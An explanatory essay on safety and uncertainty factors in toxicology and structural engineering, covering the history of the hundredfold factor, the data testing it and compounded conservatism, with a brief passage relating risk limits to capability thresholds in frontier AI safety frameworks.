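# Safety factors and uncertainty factors as margins for AI risk limits

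## What is a safety factor, and when is one used?

A safety factor is a number by which people divide a limit, or multiply a required strength, to keep some distance from harm. Toxicologists and structural engineers use safety factors, and fisheries managers use something similar. For example, suppose researchers feed a chemical to rats every day at several doses, and the highest dose at which they find no harm is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. Nobody has tested the chemical on people, so a regulator who needs a daily limit for them divides the rat dose by 100. The result is 0.05 mg per kilogram, or 3.5 mg a day for someone weighing 70 kg.

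The 5 is the point of departure, the study dose from which the calculation starts, and toxicologists call this kind of dose a no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. The 100 is usually the product of two factors of ten, one for the step from animals to people and one for differences among people. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls the resulting limit a reference dose. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) reports that most toxicologists read it as a rough estimate that could be off by about a factor of ten. A person who takes in 0.06 mg will not necessarily be poisoned, and 0.04 mg is not guaranteed to be safe for everyone.

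The vocabulary varies between fields, probably because the fields developed separately. Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found no sign that engineers and toxicologists had ever discussed their factors with each other, although both had much the same problems with them. An *uncertainty factor* is the toxicologist's safety factor, a divisor that covers one named gap in knowledge, such as how results in rats apply to people. The EPA preferred this name because "safety factor" suggests that no risk remains, which the data seldom support.

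*Margin* is the broader term for the distance between a limit and the point where one expects harm, stated as either a ratio or a difference. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, uses "safety margin" only for differences, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft in the air. A ratio and a difference that give the same limit in one case can give very different limits in another. If the harmless dose is 5 mg, dividing it by 100 or subtracting 4.95 mg gives a limit of 0.05 mg. If the harmless dose is 500 mg, dividing by 100 gives a limit of 5 mg, while subtracting 4.95 mg gives 495.05 mg. A *buffer* is a margin that someone creates by working to a limit below the true one. For example, a manager who believes that a fish stock can bear a catch of 1,000 tonnes and sets the quota at 800 has a buffer of 200 tonnes.

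### Where the factor goes

Hansson (2010), in *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits*, defines a safety factor as the ratio of the highest burden not believed to cause damage to the highest burden allowed. In the rat case, that is 5 divided by 0.05, or 100. Because the factor is a ratio, a regulator can apply it to either the harmless dose or the exposures, and the same people will pass. She can divide the harmless dose by 100 and require exposures to stay below the result, or multiply each person's exposure by 100 and check whether the product stays below 5.

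Structural engineers often do both at once. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give a simplified form of the usual method, in which a design passes if

S × γS ≤ R / γR

where S is the load, R is the resistance of the structure, and the two γ's are factors no smaller than 1. With invented numbers: a load of 100 with a factor of 1.4 counts as 140, a strength of 200 with a factor of 1.25 counts as 160, and the design passes. The inputs are usually cautious already. Engineers tend to choose for S a load that only 5% of loads exceed, and for R a strength that 95% of specimens exceed, so there is some margin in the numbers before anyone applies a factor.

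A factor can also correct an estimate. If an engineer suspects that her model underestimates loads by up to 20%, she can multiply its output by 1.25 before comparing it with anything. This seems different from adding a reserve, because she is revising her estimate of the load rather than deciding how much extra safety to add. Clausen and Cantwell doubt that the distinction survives in practice, because people multiply both kinds of factor together and the product can't be classified as either. They seem right about the product, but the reasons for each factor still differ. Better data on the model should change the 1.25, whereas a reserve chosen out of caution can stay the same until someone decides to be more or less cautious.

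Nobody can know whether dividing a dose by 100 makes people a hundred times safer. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* explains that risk falls in proportion to the safety factor only if it rises in a straight line with dose. If the relation is curved, the reduction can be larger or smaller, and the shape of the curve at very low doses is always unknown.

### Variability, uncertainty and the unforeseen

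Setting a safe dose for people from a study in rats requires allowing for both variability and uncertainty. Variability means real differences between people, species, materials or loads, while uncertainty is lack of knowledge about a quantity or a model. EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011) explains the difference with lead in drinking water. Some people drink far more water than others, and researchers can survey a population to describe that variability more precisely, but they can't reduce it. A risk model may also use a single constant for how much of the swallowed lead passes into the blood. The assessor may have a poor idea of that constant's value, and more research could narrow the range.

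The factor of 10 for differences among people mainly accounts for variability. Sources disagree about the factor of 10 for differences between animals and people. EPA's 1993 paper attributes it to uncertainty, while Hansson's encyclopedia entry attributes it to variability between species. Both descriptions can be right, because the ratio between human and rat sensitivity varies across chemicals, and nobody has measured it for the particular chemical being regulated. More study would help to find that ratio but would not necessarily shrink the factor. Clausen and Cantwell point out that if researchers learned that people were much more sensitive than rats to a substance, a divisor larger than 10 would be appropriate.

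Uncertainty can be further divided into what an analyst can quantify and what she has not foreseen at all. If a constant is poorly measured, she can give it a range and carry that range through the calculation. An error in the model itself is harder to quantify. One of EPA's examples is a nuclear plant in which two separate components lack the same washer because the same newly hired assembler put them together. An analyst who assumed the components failed independently and multiplied their failure probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance of both failing, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

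Engineers want their factors to cover all of this. Hansson lists five things for which a factor should compensate:

- loads higher than expected
- materials worse than expected
- imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for instance in the design

Loads and materials vary, and in principle probability distributions could describe this variation, but in practice there are too few data on the extreme values, where failures occur. For example, the gamma and lognormal distributions may fit test results on a material about equally well, agreeing closely in the middle, yet they can differ enormously in the tails. The remaining items on the list are errors in the theory or in its use. Hansson sees no meaningful probability to calculate for these, and it is hard to see how a calculation could account for the chance that it is itself wrong.

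A safety factor can protect against some unforeseen failures, perhaps more than a probability estimate can, but not all of them. A bridge with a factor of 2 on its load has some protection against an unknown weakness if that weakness causes collapse by lowering the load the bridge can bear. The same factor may do little if a ship hits a pier. Hansson advises applying a factor to every mechanism that threatens the structure, with one for permanent bending, say, and another for fatigue, but engineers can only do this for mechanisms that somebody has thought of.

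### How people reason with a safety factor rule

The philosophers Clausen and Cantwell ask what someone is doing when she relies on such a number. Their first example is the rule that a driver on a highway should stay at least three seconds behind the car in front. The driver needs to measure only one quantity, and can do so by counting. But the choice of three seconds reflects knowledge of reaction times and brakes, and a judgment about how much a quicker journey is worth against the chance of a crash. Two seconds would leave too little time for people who react slowly, and four would add more safety than seems necessary. Clausen and Cantwell call this satisficing with respect to safety, after the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on what is good enough instead of searching for the best.

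On one reconstruction, the toxicologist's rule is that a dose below the NOAEL divided by the uncertainty factor is unlikely to put humans at appreciable risk. The rule assumes monotonicity, meaning that a smaller dose is never more likely to cause the harm than a larger one. Toxicologists debate whether this always holds. If a substance did more damage at a low dose than at a higher one, dividing the NOAEL by 100 might put the limit in the more harmful range. The words "unlikely" and "appreciable" also involve a value judgement, since a rat study can't settle whether a chance of one in a thousand counts as unlikely or only one in a million does.

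People use the rule both to decide what research to request and to interpret the results. A regulator who wants to find a safe dose for humans knows that she can calculate one from a NOAEL and a suitable divisor, so she forms an intention to request an animal study. Clausen and Cantwell call this "leftward" reasoning because it runs from regulation, on the right of their diagram, to research, on the left. When the study gives a NOAEL of 5 mg, she divides it by 100 and reasons "rightward" to the belief that doses under 0.05 mg are acceptably safe. Both inferences are very easy, and Clausen and Cantwell suspect that this explains much of the rule's popularity.

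People use a safety factor when they are uncertain, have limited time, money or permissible experiments, and cannot put off a decision. If they knew the probabilities, could compare the values at stake and had unlimited time, they could work out which limit has the best expected result. Clausen and Cantwell therefore treat the use of a safety factor as a method for deciding, not as the standard that makes a decision right.

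Clausen and Cantwell use invented figures to show that a dose under the limit can still be harmful, although most users assume that any such dose is safe and that a somewhat higher one may well be too. In their example, a study of a substance that blinds rats gives a NOAEL of 4 mg per kilogram, but statistically the highest harmless dose for rats could be anywhere from 2 to 7.3. Data on other chemicals suggest that humans are between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive as rats. Combining the two ranges puts the highest harmless human dose between about 0.15 and 33 mg, with at least 90% confidence. Dividing the NOAEL by the usual animal-to-human factor of ten gives a limit of 0.4 mg, well above the lower end of that range. A regulator who declares 0.4 mg safe goes beyond her evidence and takes what Clausen and Cantwell, borrowing a term, call an epistemic risk, meaning that she does not know how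 large a danger she is accepting.

### Risk limits and capability thresholds

A decision-maker can also limit the probability of harm directly by setting a *risk limit*, which is the greatest probability of a stated harm that they will accept. In US aviation, for instance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that developers of the most advanced AI systems should define similar limits, for example on how much a system may add to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Developers have mostly set *capability thresholds* instead, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer or a rule requires further safeguards or a halt. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial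 Intelligence* (2025) describes these as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks. Developers use them because capability is easier to assess than risk. A developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a toxin, for example. But to estimate the probability that someone will kill with that help, it would also have to know how many people want to, how competent they are and how well prepared society is, and there are few past incidents to learn from. Given this difficulty, Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies define risk limits first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then make decisions mainly by those thresholds.

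The substitution works only as well as the link between capability and harm, which developers have often left vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but found no explicit connection between that definition and the company's capability thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that industry thresholds often don't specify whether the model's user is a novice or an expert. This makes a margin awkward to state. The toxicologist's factor of 100 relates a dose in rats to a dose in people, both measured in milligrams per kilogram, whereas a test score and a probability of mass death have no common unit.

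### Two charges against the numbers

Critics of safety factors say the numbers are arbitrary. EPA's own paper concedes that the original choice in toxicology "appears to have been rather arbitrary", though it adds that later analysis of data lent it some support. In engineering, *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* goes further, arguing that no single value of a safety factor has any engineering significance and that the probability of failure should replace it. Lacasse (2022), of the Norwegian Geotechnical Institute, notes that a factor of 1.5 can go with very different chances of failure. For example, an average load of 100 and an average strength of 150 give a factor of 1.5. If the gap between load and strength follows a normal distribution, the probability of failure is about 3 in 10 million when the standard deviation of the gap is 10, and about 1 in 10 when it is 40.

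Clausen and Cantwell offer a partial defence of long-standing factors. People have presumably adjusted them bit by bit after accidents or new findings, so a number may rest on good reasons whose details nobody remembers. This is hard to check. Some EPA scientists cite the absence of widespread harm as evidence that the traditional factors are adequate. Others in the agency disagree, and a small increase in a common illness would be easy to miss.

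The other criticism is that the factors multiply. EPA's 1993 table has four standard factors of ten: for differences among people, for applying animal results to people, for studies shorter than a lifetime, and for studies that found no harmless dose. A chemical with all four gaps would get a divisor of 10,000. FEMA, the US emergency agency, describes EPA as typically using 10 or 3 for each gap, with combined reductions of up to 3,000, which would turn 5 mg into less than 0.002 mg. Each factor may be reasonable alone, but the product guards against a chemical that is bad in every respect at once. Still, removing a factor is not obviously the answer. In the invented case of the blinded rats, the factor of ten for animals was too small by itself. A second factor of ten, for differences among people, would have brought the limit down to 0.04 mg, below the whole range, but only by using up the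 margin meant for those differences.

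## Why do toxicologists divide by ten for animals and ten for people?

The factor of 100 began as a single number, and toxicologists split it into two tens only later. Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed it in 1954 in *100-Fold Margin of Safety*. To set a safe level for additives and contaminants in food, they divided the NOAEL from a long animal study by 100. Food regulators call the result an acceptable daily intake, which is much the same as EPA's reference dose.

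*Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors* (Dourson and Stara, 1983) summarises Lehman and Fitzhugh's reasons for the number. Besides differences between species and among people, they considered that some people are ill, whereas laboratory animals are healthy, and that the many chemicals in a diet might make each other more harmful. They also mentioned that people were 4 or 10 times as sensitive to arsenic or fluorine in food as dogs or rats were, but two substances are weak evidence for a rule about all chemicals.

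In 1957 a joint committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) accepted the factor "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary" (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013, *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*). The committee added two reasons of its own, that a study uses few animals while a great many people eat the food, and that it is hard to estimate how much of a chemical those people take in.

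By the early 1980s toxicologists had come to read the safety factor of 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people, multiplied by another 10 for differences among people. Separating the two was useful because assessors could drop the first when they didn't need to extrapolate from animals. In 1977, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences advised dividing by only 10 when there were good long-term data on people.

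The new reading of the factor of 100 did not allow for chemicals that make each other more harmful. In 1981 an FAO/WHO meeting on pesticide residues considered these interactions but left its method unchanged, reasoning that the possible interactions were unlimited and the data scarce. Martin and colleagues point out that the meeting did not claim that 100 was large enough to cover interactions too. Regulators had dropped one of the original reasons for the number but kept the number, which suggests that it never depended much on those reasons.

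### The formula and its further factors

With every factor included, the formula for a reference dose (RfD) is

RfD = NOAEL / (A × H × S × L × D)

where A stands for animals, H for humans, S for a short study, L for a study in which even the lowest dose did harm, and D for missing studies. Nielsen, Heiger-Bernays and colleagues (2023), in *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks*, explain that EPA sets each factor at 1, 3 or 10, with 1 meaning that there is no gap to cover. The 3 is a rounded square root of 10, so it counts as half of a factor of ten when one multiplies.

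Toxicologists add a factor for short studies because a few months of dosing may miss harm that takes years to appear. In the 1970s the FDA divided by 1,000 instead of 100 in such cases. Dourson and Stara checked the extra ten against older experiments on rats and dogs, in which researchers had tested the same chemicals for about three months on average and for two years. In more than half of the 52 comparisons, the dose from the short study was no more than twice the dose from the long one. In about 96% it was less than ten times as high, so a factor of ten is generous for most chemicals.

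When every dose in a study did harm, the assessor has to start from the lowest one, called the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level, or LOAEL. In the experiments that Dourson and Stara used, the LOAEL was never more than ten times the NOAEL, and in 96% of cases it was at most five times the NOAEL. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the ratio partly depends on how far apart the experimenters spaced the doses. In 1980 EPA recommended dividing the LOAEL by a factor between 1 and 10, depending on how severe the harm was. The factor might be 10 if the lowest dose killed liver cells, but 3 might be enough if it only caused fat to build up in the liver.

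An early FDA rule illustrates the factor for missing studies. The agency normally wanted results from two species. If it had a short study in only one, it divided by 2,000 instead of 1,000, expecting the extra factor of 2 to cover the likely difference between species. Swedish and EU guidance has since recommended a factor of up to 10 where the available studies do not properly address effects on children.

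Dourson and Stara give the example of a chemical that does no harm to mice at 100 mg per kilogram a day in a short study. The assessor divides by ten for differences between species, by ten for differences among people, and by ten because the study was short. The limit is then 0.1 mg per kilogram a day, or 7 mg a day for a person who weighs 70 kg. If 100 mg had been the lowest dose tested and had badly damaged the animals' livers, another factor of ten would have reduced the limit to 0.7 mg a day.

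### The first attempt to find support for the tens

Dourson and Stara, who worked at EPA, concluded that the factors "are not arbitrary as is commonly perceived". One of their two kinds of evidence for the species factor was a calculation from body size. Small animals have more surface area per kilogram than large ones, and many biological processes follow surface area more closely than weight. If equal doses per unit of surface area are equally toxic, the equivalent dose per kilogram is lower in the larger animal by the cube root of the ratio of the body weights. For a rat of 0.33 kg and a person of 70 kg, that is the cube root of 212, or about 6. For a mouse of 0.03 kg it is about 13, so a factor of ten would be more than enough for rats but too small for mice.

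They also had direct comparisons of toxic doses. In one dataset on poisonous metals, people were between 2.5 and 152 times as sensitive as rats, with a geometric mean of about 12. For some pesticides, the geometric mean was about 11 for single doses and about 3 for long exposure. These figures support ten as a typical ratio, at least for single doses, but not as an upper limit, because a factor equal to the average would be too small for roughly half of all chemicals.

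To estimate how much people differ in sensitivity, Dourson and Stara had to use data from rats, because there were no comparable human data. They took 490 experiments that measured how the death rate rose with the dose of a chemical. The more gradually the death rate rises, the more the rats differ in sensitivity. They calculated how far a dose that killed half the rats would have to fall to kill only about one in a thousand. On average it had to fall by a factor of 2.4, and a factor of ten was enough for 92% of the chemicals.

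Dourson and Stara called this support indirect, because death is not the kind of harm a reference dose is meant to prevent. The rats were also more alike than people are. Dourson and Stara cited one estimate that sensitivity to fluorine and nitrates varied 6-fold among children, and another that children and adults generally differed 3- to 5-fold. Multiplying these gives an 18- to 30-fold range in humans, well above ten.

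Dourson and Stara also showed how much the limit depends on whether assessors use cautious or average factors. For the mouse study, they replaced the three factors of ten with 2.4 for differences among people, 13.3 for differences between species and 2.0 for the length of the study. This raised the limit from 0.1 to about 1.6 mg per kilogram. They suggested that regulators could report the whole range instead of one value.

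### How the body handles a substance, and how it responds

In the early 1990s the toxicologist Renwick proposed splitting each factor of ten into two parts. One part covers toxicokinetics, which is how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a substance. The other covers toxicodynamics, which is how the body responds to the amount that reaches its tissues. Two people who swallow the same dose may have different concentrations in their blood because one breaks the chemical down more slowly. They may also react differently to the same concentration because one has a more sensitive liver.

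Renwick assigned 4.0 to kinetics and 2.5 to dynamics. In 1994 the International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS) adopted his values for the factor that covers differences between species. It divided the factor for differences among people equally, because it judged that people vary about as much in kinetics as in dynamics.

| Factor | How the body handles the substance | How the body responds | Product |
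|---|---|---|---|
| Animals to people | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Differences among people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

Martin and colleagues describe how Renwick arrived at a factor of 4.0 for kinetic differences among people. He had data on healthy adults for an artificial sweetener and six medicines. For five of these seven substances, the standard deviation was at most 80% of the mean. If the values follow a normal distribution with that spread, the 99th percentile is 2.9 times the mean, and Renwick raised this to 4 because the studies were small. For dynamics he chose 2.5, although his data would have supported a higher value. He also acknowledged that the data on differences between species would justify a factor of ten for kinetics alone.

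Renwick kept the components small so that they would multiply to 100 and his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants". The split is therefore not independent evidence that ten is the right size. It is useful because an assessor who has measured how people break down a particular chemical can replace the matching component and keep the others.

### Do measured differences stay within ten?

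Martin and colleagues reviewed the data gathered since 1983. Some of the most direct comparisons between animals and people come from cancer drugs, because doctors give them to patients at doses close to the toxic range. One study of 61 such drugs divided the dose that killed a tenth of the animals by the highest dose that patients could tolerate. The ratio was above 10 for 37% of the drugs in mice and 19% in rats, but only 5% in monkeys and 3% in dogs. The same factor of ten is therefore far more cautious for a study in dogs than for one in mice, and body size would explain much of this pattern.

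Cancer drugs are an odd sample, however. Patients with advanced cancer may be more sensitive than healthy adults, doctors usually inject the drugs, and many of the drugs attack dividing cells directly, which most chemicals do not. Comparisons between animal species cover a wider range of substances and also show a large spread. In one set of 184 substances, the harmless dose for mice was typically about 4 times that for rats, but for one substance in twenty it was more than 70 times as high. Calabrese and Baldwin derived a species factor of 26 from a large collection of data on aquatic species, on the theory that differences in sensitivity grow with evolutionary distance. Differences among aquatic species are a doubtful guide to the difference between a rat and a person, but this result also gives no reason to think that ten is a worst case.

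For people, the results depend on which people are counted. Renwick and Lazarus estimated from data on about 60 compounds that 9,000 in a million healthy adults would fall outside the factor of 3.16 for kinetics. Their estimate for dynamics was 19,000 in a million. But few people are extreme in both respects, and they estimated that only 162 in a million would fall outside the combined factor of ten.

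The kinetic factor of 3.16 protects babies and people with unusual enzymes less well. In a study of 44 drugs, the drug stayed in the body more than 3.16 times as long as in the average adult for 70% of premature babies in their first week, and for about a quarter of babies between one week and two months old. No children between two months and 18 years exceeded the factor. Dourson and colleagues calculated that the factor was large enough to cover infants and children for 91% of a different set of 22 substances. Some adults inherit a form of an enzyme that breaks down certain drugs very slowly. To protect 99% of them, the factor would have to be as high as 26 for one such enzyme and 52 for another. These figures may overstate the danger, because the body can sometimes dispose of a substance by another route.

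The purpose of the factor of ten for people is also unclear. Chiu (2020), in *Recent Probabilistic and Computational Advances in Dose-Response Assessment*, lists three possible meanings. It could mean that the most sensitive person is ten times as sensitive as the least sensitive, or that sensitive people are ten times as sensitive as typical ones. Chiu prefers a third meaning, that for most chemicals sensitive people are *at most* ten times as sensitive as typical people. This still depends on how many chemicals count as "most" and who counts as sensitive. A factor of ten is enough for about 90% of chemicals if the sensitive group is the most sensitive 5% of people, but for only about 70% if it is the most sensitive 1%.

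### The risk that remains at existing limits

A reference dose does not come with an estimate of how many people it would harm. In *Beyond the RfD*, Chiu, Axelrad and colleagues (2018) tried to supply such estimates for 608 chemicals. They collected 1,464 existing reference doses and the effects behind them, then recalculated the doses using a published WHO method. They obtained 1,522 results because some effects fitted two kinds of model.

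The method begins with a benchmark dose, the dose that causes an effect of a chosen size, such as harm in 10% of the animals. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to all of a study's results, so it depends less than a NOAEL does on which doses the experimenters tested. Where only a NOAEL was available, Chiu and colleagues treated it as a rough estimate of the benchmark dose. They then scaled the dose for body size and replaced each fixed factor with a probability distribution based on past data.

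Combining the distributions gives a range for the dose at which a chosen share of people, usually 1%, would show the effect. The low end of that range is the "probabilistic reference dose", and there is 95% confidence that the true dose is higher. For example, *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* (2026) applies this method to HFPO-DA, an industrial fluorine compound. The animal study gave a benchmark dose between 0.20 and 0.53 mg per kilogram. The dose that affects a typical person could be 2.2 to 42 times the dose that affects someone among the most sensitive 1%. The probabilistic reference dose was 0.0005 mg per kilogram, half the 0.001 from the ordinary method.

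Chiu and colleagues found that most of the traditional reference doses they examined were within a factor of ten of the probabilistic ones. At most of the traditional doses, their median estimate was that fewer than 1 person in 10,000 would show the effect, but the upper end of the 90% range was typically a few percent of the population and sometimes much more. Nielsen and colleagues summarise the same results somewhat more favourably. They put the share of people affected between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for most doses, at 95% confidence, but note an extreme case of 62%.

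A few percent would be a large number of people if a whole country took in a chemical at its limit. But this figure is a pessimistic bound rather than a forecast, and the effects ranged from changes in blood chemistry to death. Even when the starting point was a NOAEL from a long study, the high and low estimates of the safe dose typically differed by a factor of about 100. The lack of benchmark doses contributed most to this uncertainty, followed by uncertainty about how much people differ. The distributions may also understate the risk because, as Nielsen and colleagues note, most of the human data came from healthy adults in clinical trials.

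Several groups want regulators to adopt the probabilistic method. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* (2023), a consensus statement, recommended replacing the reference dose with doses tied to a stated risk. In recommendations to EPA, the UCSF Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment (2025) argued that the agency's factor of ten for differences among people is too small. According to *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data*, some EPA scientists have tried the method on the irritant acrolein, but the agency had not made it part of its rules by 2026.

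### Are the tens arbitrary?

The critics are right that Lehman and Fitzhugh chose 100 before there was much evidence for it, and that Renwick fitted his components to the total. But a number chosen for convenience can still be about right, and researchers have since been able to check. Martin and colleagues calculated from one of the better data sets that 100 would be too small for 15–20% of chemicals tested in rats. Other analyses of rodent studies put the share between under 5% and nearly 40%, depending on the distributions the analysts assumed.

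By the calculation of Martin and colleagues, a divisor of about 15 would be enough for half of the chemicals tested in rats, but covering 95% of them would take more than 300. This is evidence against a divisor of 5, which would fail for most chemicals, and against a routine divisor of 10,000, which hardly any would need. The data can't show whether 50, 100 or 300 is best, because that depends on how many chemicals the rule should get right and how many people it should protect. Regulators did not decide this before they adopted 100.

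Toxicologists still have not fully decided how much risk the factors should allow. WHO defines an acceptable daily intake as a dose "without appreciable risk", but no agency has set a legally binding number for that risk. Hattis and colleagues proposed that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 person in 100,000 should show even a mild effect. Martin and colleagues conclude that the factor of ten for people falls short of this standard even for healthy adults. Given Chiu's results, someone who accepts a median estimate of 1 in 10,000 could find most existing limits satisfactory. If a committee had first agreed to cover 95% of chemicals, it would have had a reason to choose a number near 300 and to change it when better data came in.

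## What happens when several cautious factors are multiplied?

If toxicologists chose each factor to be large enough for 95% of chemicals, the product of several factors would usually be large enough for more than 95%. Suppose they use a factor of 10 for the step from animals to people and another 10 because the study was short, but a particular chemical needs 12 for the first and 8 for the second. The first factor is too small, but the product is 100 and the chemical needs only 96. The excess in the second factor makes up for the shortfall in the first. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) uses "compounded conservatism" or "creeping safety" for the extra caution that results from multiplying several separately cautious values.

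### How far the product overshoots

The effect is easiest to calculate for lognormal quantities, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution. Such a quantity is as likely to exceed ten times its median as to fall below a tenth of it.

Take k independent lognormal quantities, and let the logarithm of each have the same standard deviation, σ. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so an assessor who picks the 95th percentile of one quantity goes 1.645σ above the mean of its logarithm. Multiplying quantities means adding their logarithms. The product of k such values is therefore 1.645kσ above the mean on the logarithmic scale. But the logarithm of the true product has a standard deviation of only σ√k, because some quantities will be low when others are high. The number of standard deviations above the mean is

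1.645kσ / (σ√k) = 1.645√k

and the normal distribution converts this into a percentile.

| Quantities, each at its 95th percentile | Standard deviations above the mean | Percentile of the product | Chance that the product is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 99.0% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 99.8% | 1 in 460 |
| 4 | 3.29 | 99.95% | 1 in 2,000 |

Since σ cancels out, the product's percentile is the same whether the quantities are uncertain by a factor of 2 or a factor of 1,000. It does depend on the percentile chosen for each quantity. Three values at the 90th percentile give a product at about the 98.7th, while three medians give the product's median.

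A regulator can't work out from a percentile alone how much lower the limit has become. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, therefore compares the percentile with a ratio, F, which is the product of the cautious values divided by the actual value at the chosen percentile of the product. With three equal lognormal quantities, F is about 2.4 if each 95th percentile is twice the median and about 19 if each is ten times the median, although both products are at the 99.8th percentile. Cullen also examined five published simulations and found that caution compounded dramatically in some cases and less noticeably in others.

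Critics have sometimes exaggerated the effect. If each of five estimates has a 5% chance of being too low, they raise 0.05 to the fifth power and conclude that the product of the estimates has a 1 in 3 million chance of being too low. Finkel (1989), in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, points out that this counts only the cases in which all five estimates are too low. The product can also be too low because one estimate is so far off that it outweighs the other four. By the formula above, the chance for five equal lognormal quantities is about 1 in 8,500, which is still small but several hundred times larger.

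### When the effect is weaker

If the quantities rise and fall together, the highs and lows no longer cancel out. With complete dependence, the product of the 95th percentiles is the 95th percentile of the product. For three quantities whose logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, the product of the 95th percentiles is at about the 98th percentile. Finkel gives a realistic example of dependence, in which an assessor who overlooks a route of exposure may underestimate both how much of a chemical people take in and how many people are exposed.

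The effect also shrinks when one quantity is much more uncertain than the others. Suppose the logarithm of one quantity has ten times the standard deviation of each of the other two. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles then gives a value at only about the 97.5th percentile of the product, because almost all the uncertainty comes from that one quantity and the assessor has allowed for it only once.

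A factor adds no caution if it is only a typical value. If an assessor uses the 95th percentile for one of two equally uncertain gaps and the median for the other, the product is at about the 88th percentile of the combined gap, because the second gap adds uncertainty but no margin. The factor of 100 may be similar, since Dourson and Stara's comparisons suggest that its factor of ten for animals is closer to a typical value than to an upper bound.

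### What the data suggest for one to four gaps

Gaylor and Kodell (2000), in *Percentiles of the Product of Uncertainty Factors for Establishing Probabilistic Reference Doses*, used measured ratios rather than invented ones, taken from databases on the four gaps that EPA's standard factors of ten cover. The ratios were roughly lognormal across chemicals, so Gaylor and Kodell could estimate percentiles of the product directly. They proposed a "Rule of 3s", which starts at 33 for one gap and multiplies by about three for each further gap. These totals exceed the estimated 95th percentile, and another factor of three brings them near the 99th.

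| Gaps | Product of tens | Gaylor and Kodell, above the 95th percentile | Gaylor and Kodell, near the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 33 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 300 | 900 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 900 | 2,700 |

On these figures, the traditional method is too cautious only when there are three or four gaps. With one gap, its factor of ten is smaller than the recommended 33, although Gaylor and Kodell describe tens as reasonable and conservative. Their 33 is a round number above the 95th percentile, so the shortfall may be smaller than it appears in the table. The result also depends on the database. By Martin and colleagues' figures, a factor of more than 300, not 100, would be needed to cover 95% of chemicals tested in rats.

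The number of factors is also an incomplete measure of caution, because assessors may lower the dose before applying any of them. If rats breathe air containing 100 mg of a chemical per cubic metre for six hours a day, five days a week, EPA averages this over the whole week and starts from 17.9 mg. That is reasonable if harm depends on the total amount inhaled, but if it depends only on the peak concentration, the averaging makes the limit 5.6 times stricter than necessary. This extra strictness doesn't appear in the list of uncertainty factors, and EPA accepts it as an automatic margin of protection.

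Compounding can also make a regulator more cautious than it intends to be. Under Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, EPA can choose cleanup standards that leave a cancer risk between one in a million and one in 10,000, according to *Should Environmental Engineers Trust Risk Assessments?*. EPA also decided that no more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed should face a risk above the goal. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argue that EPA's guidance to assessors combines so many cautious values that the resulting cleanups are far more protective than these targets require. For example, an assessor may assume that a person drinks an unusually large amount of water, lives at the site for an unusually long time and absorbs an unusually large share of the chemical. If each assumption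 were at the 95th percentile of the population, and the three were independent and equally variable, only about 1 person in 460 would exceed the combined estimate.

### The charge that uneven caution distorts priorities

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) argue in *The Perils of Prudence* that extra caution can increase the total risk to the public. They were writing about chemicals that may cause cancer, for which EPA estimated a risk instead of dividing a harmless dose by a safety factor. Assessors multiplied estimates of emissions, exposure and the cancer risk per unit of exposure, and they tended to choose a high value for each. For example, they might assume that a factory always ran at full capacity, or that someone spent a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

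Nichols and Zeckhauser calculate that if a risk is the product of five independent factors, and an assessor uses twice the expected value of each, the estimate will be 32 times the expected risk. They also cite an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which analysts tried just two options for each of three choices: rat or mouse data, scaling by body weight or by surface area, and a straight or curved relation between dose and risk. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody could say which combination was right, but EPA's usual procedure would have taken the most cautious option for each choice.

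Nichols and Zeckhauser mainly object that risk estimates are too high by different factors. If the factor were the same for every estimate, regulators could still rank risks correctly. But suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, and assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are competing pesticides, a regulator who bans B may lead farmers to use more of A.

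EPA's caution was uneven partly because it used results from the most sensitive animals tested. Under this rule, testing another species can only raise the risk estimate or leave it unchanged, so the best-studied chemicals may look the most dangerous. Finkel, who defends much of EPA's caution, agrees that such a rule gives a company little reason to pay for another test.

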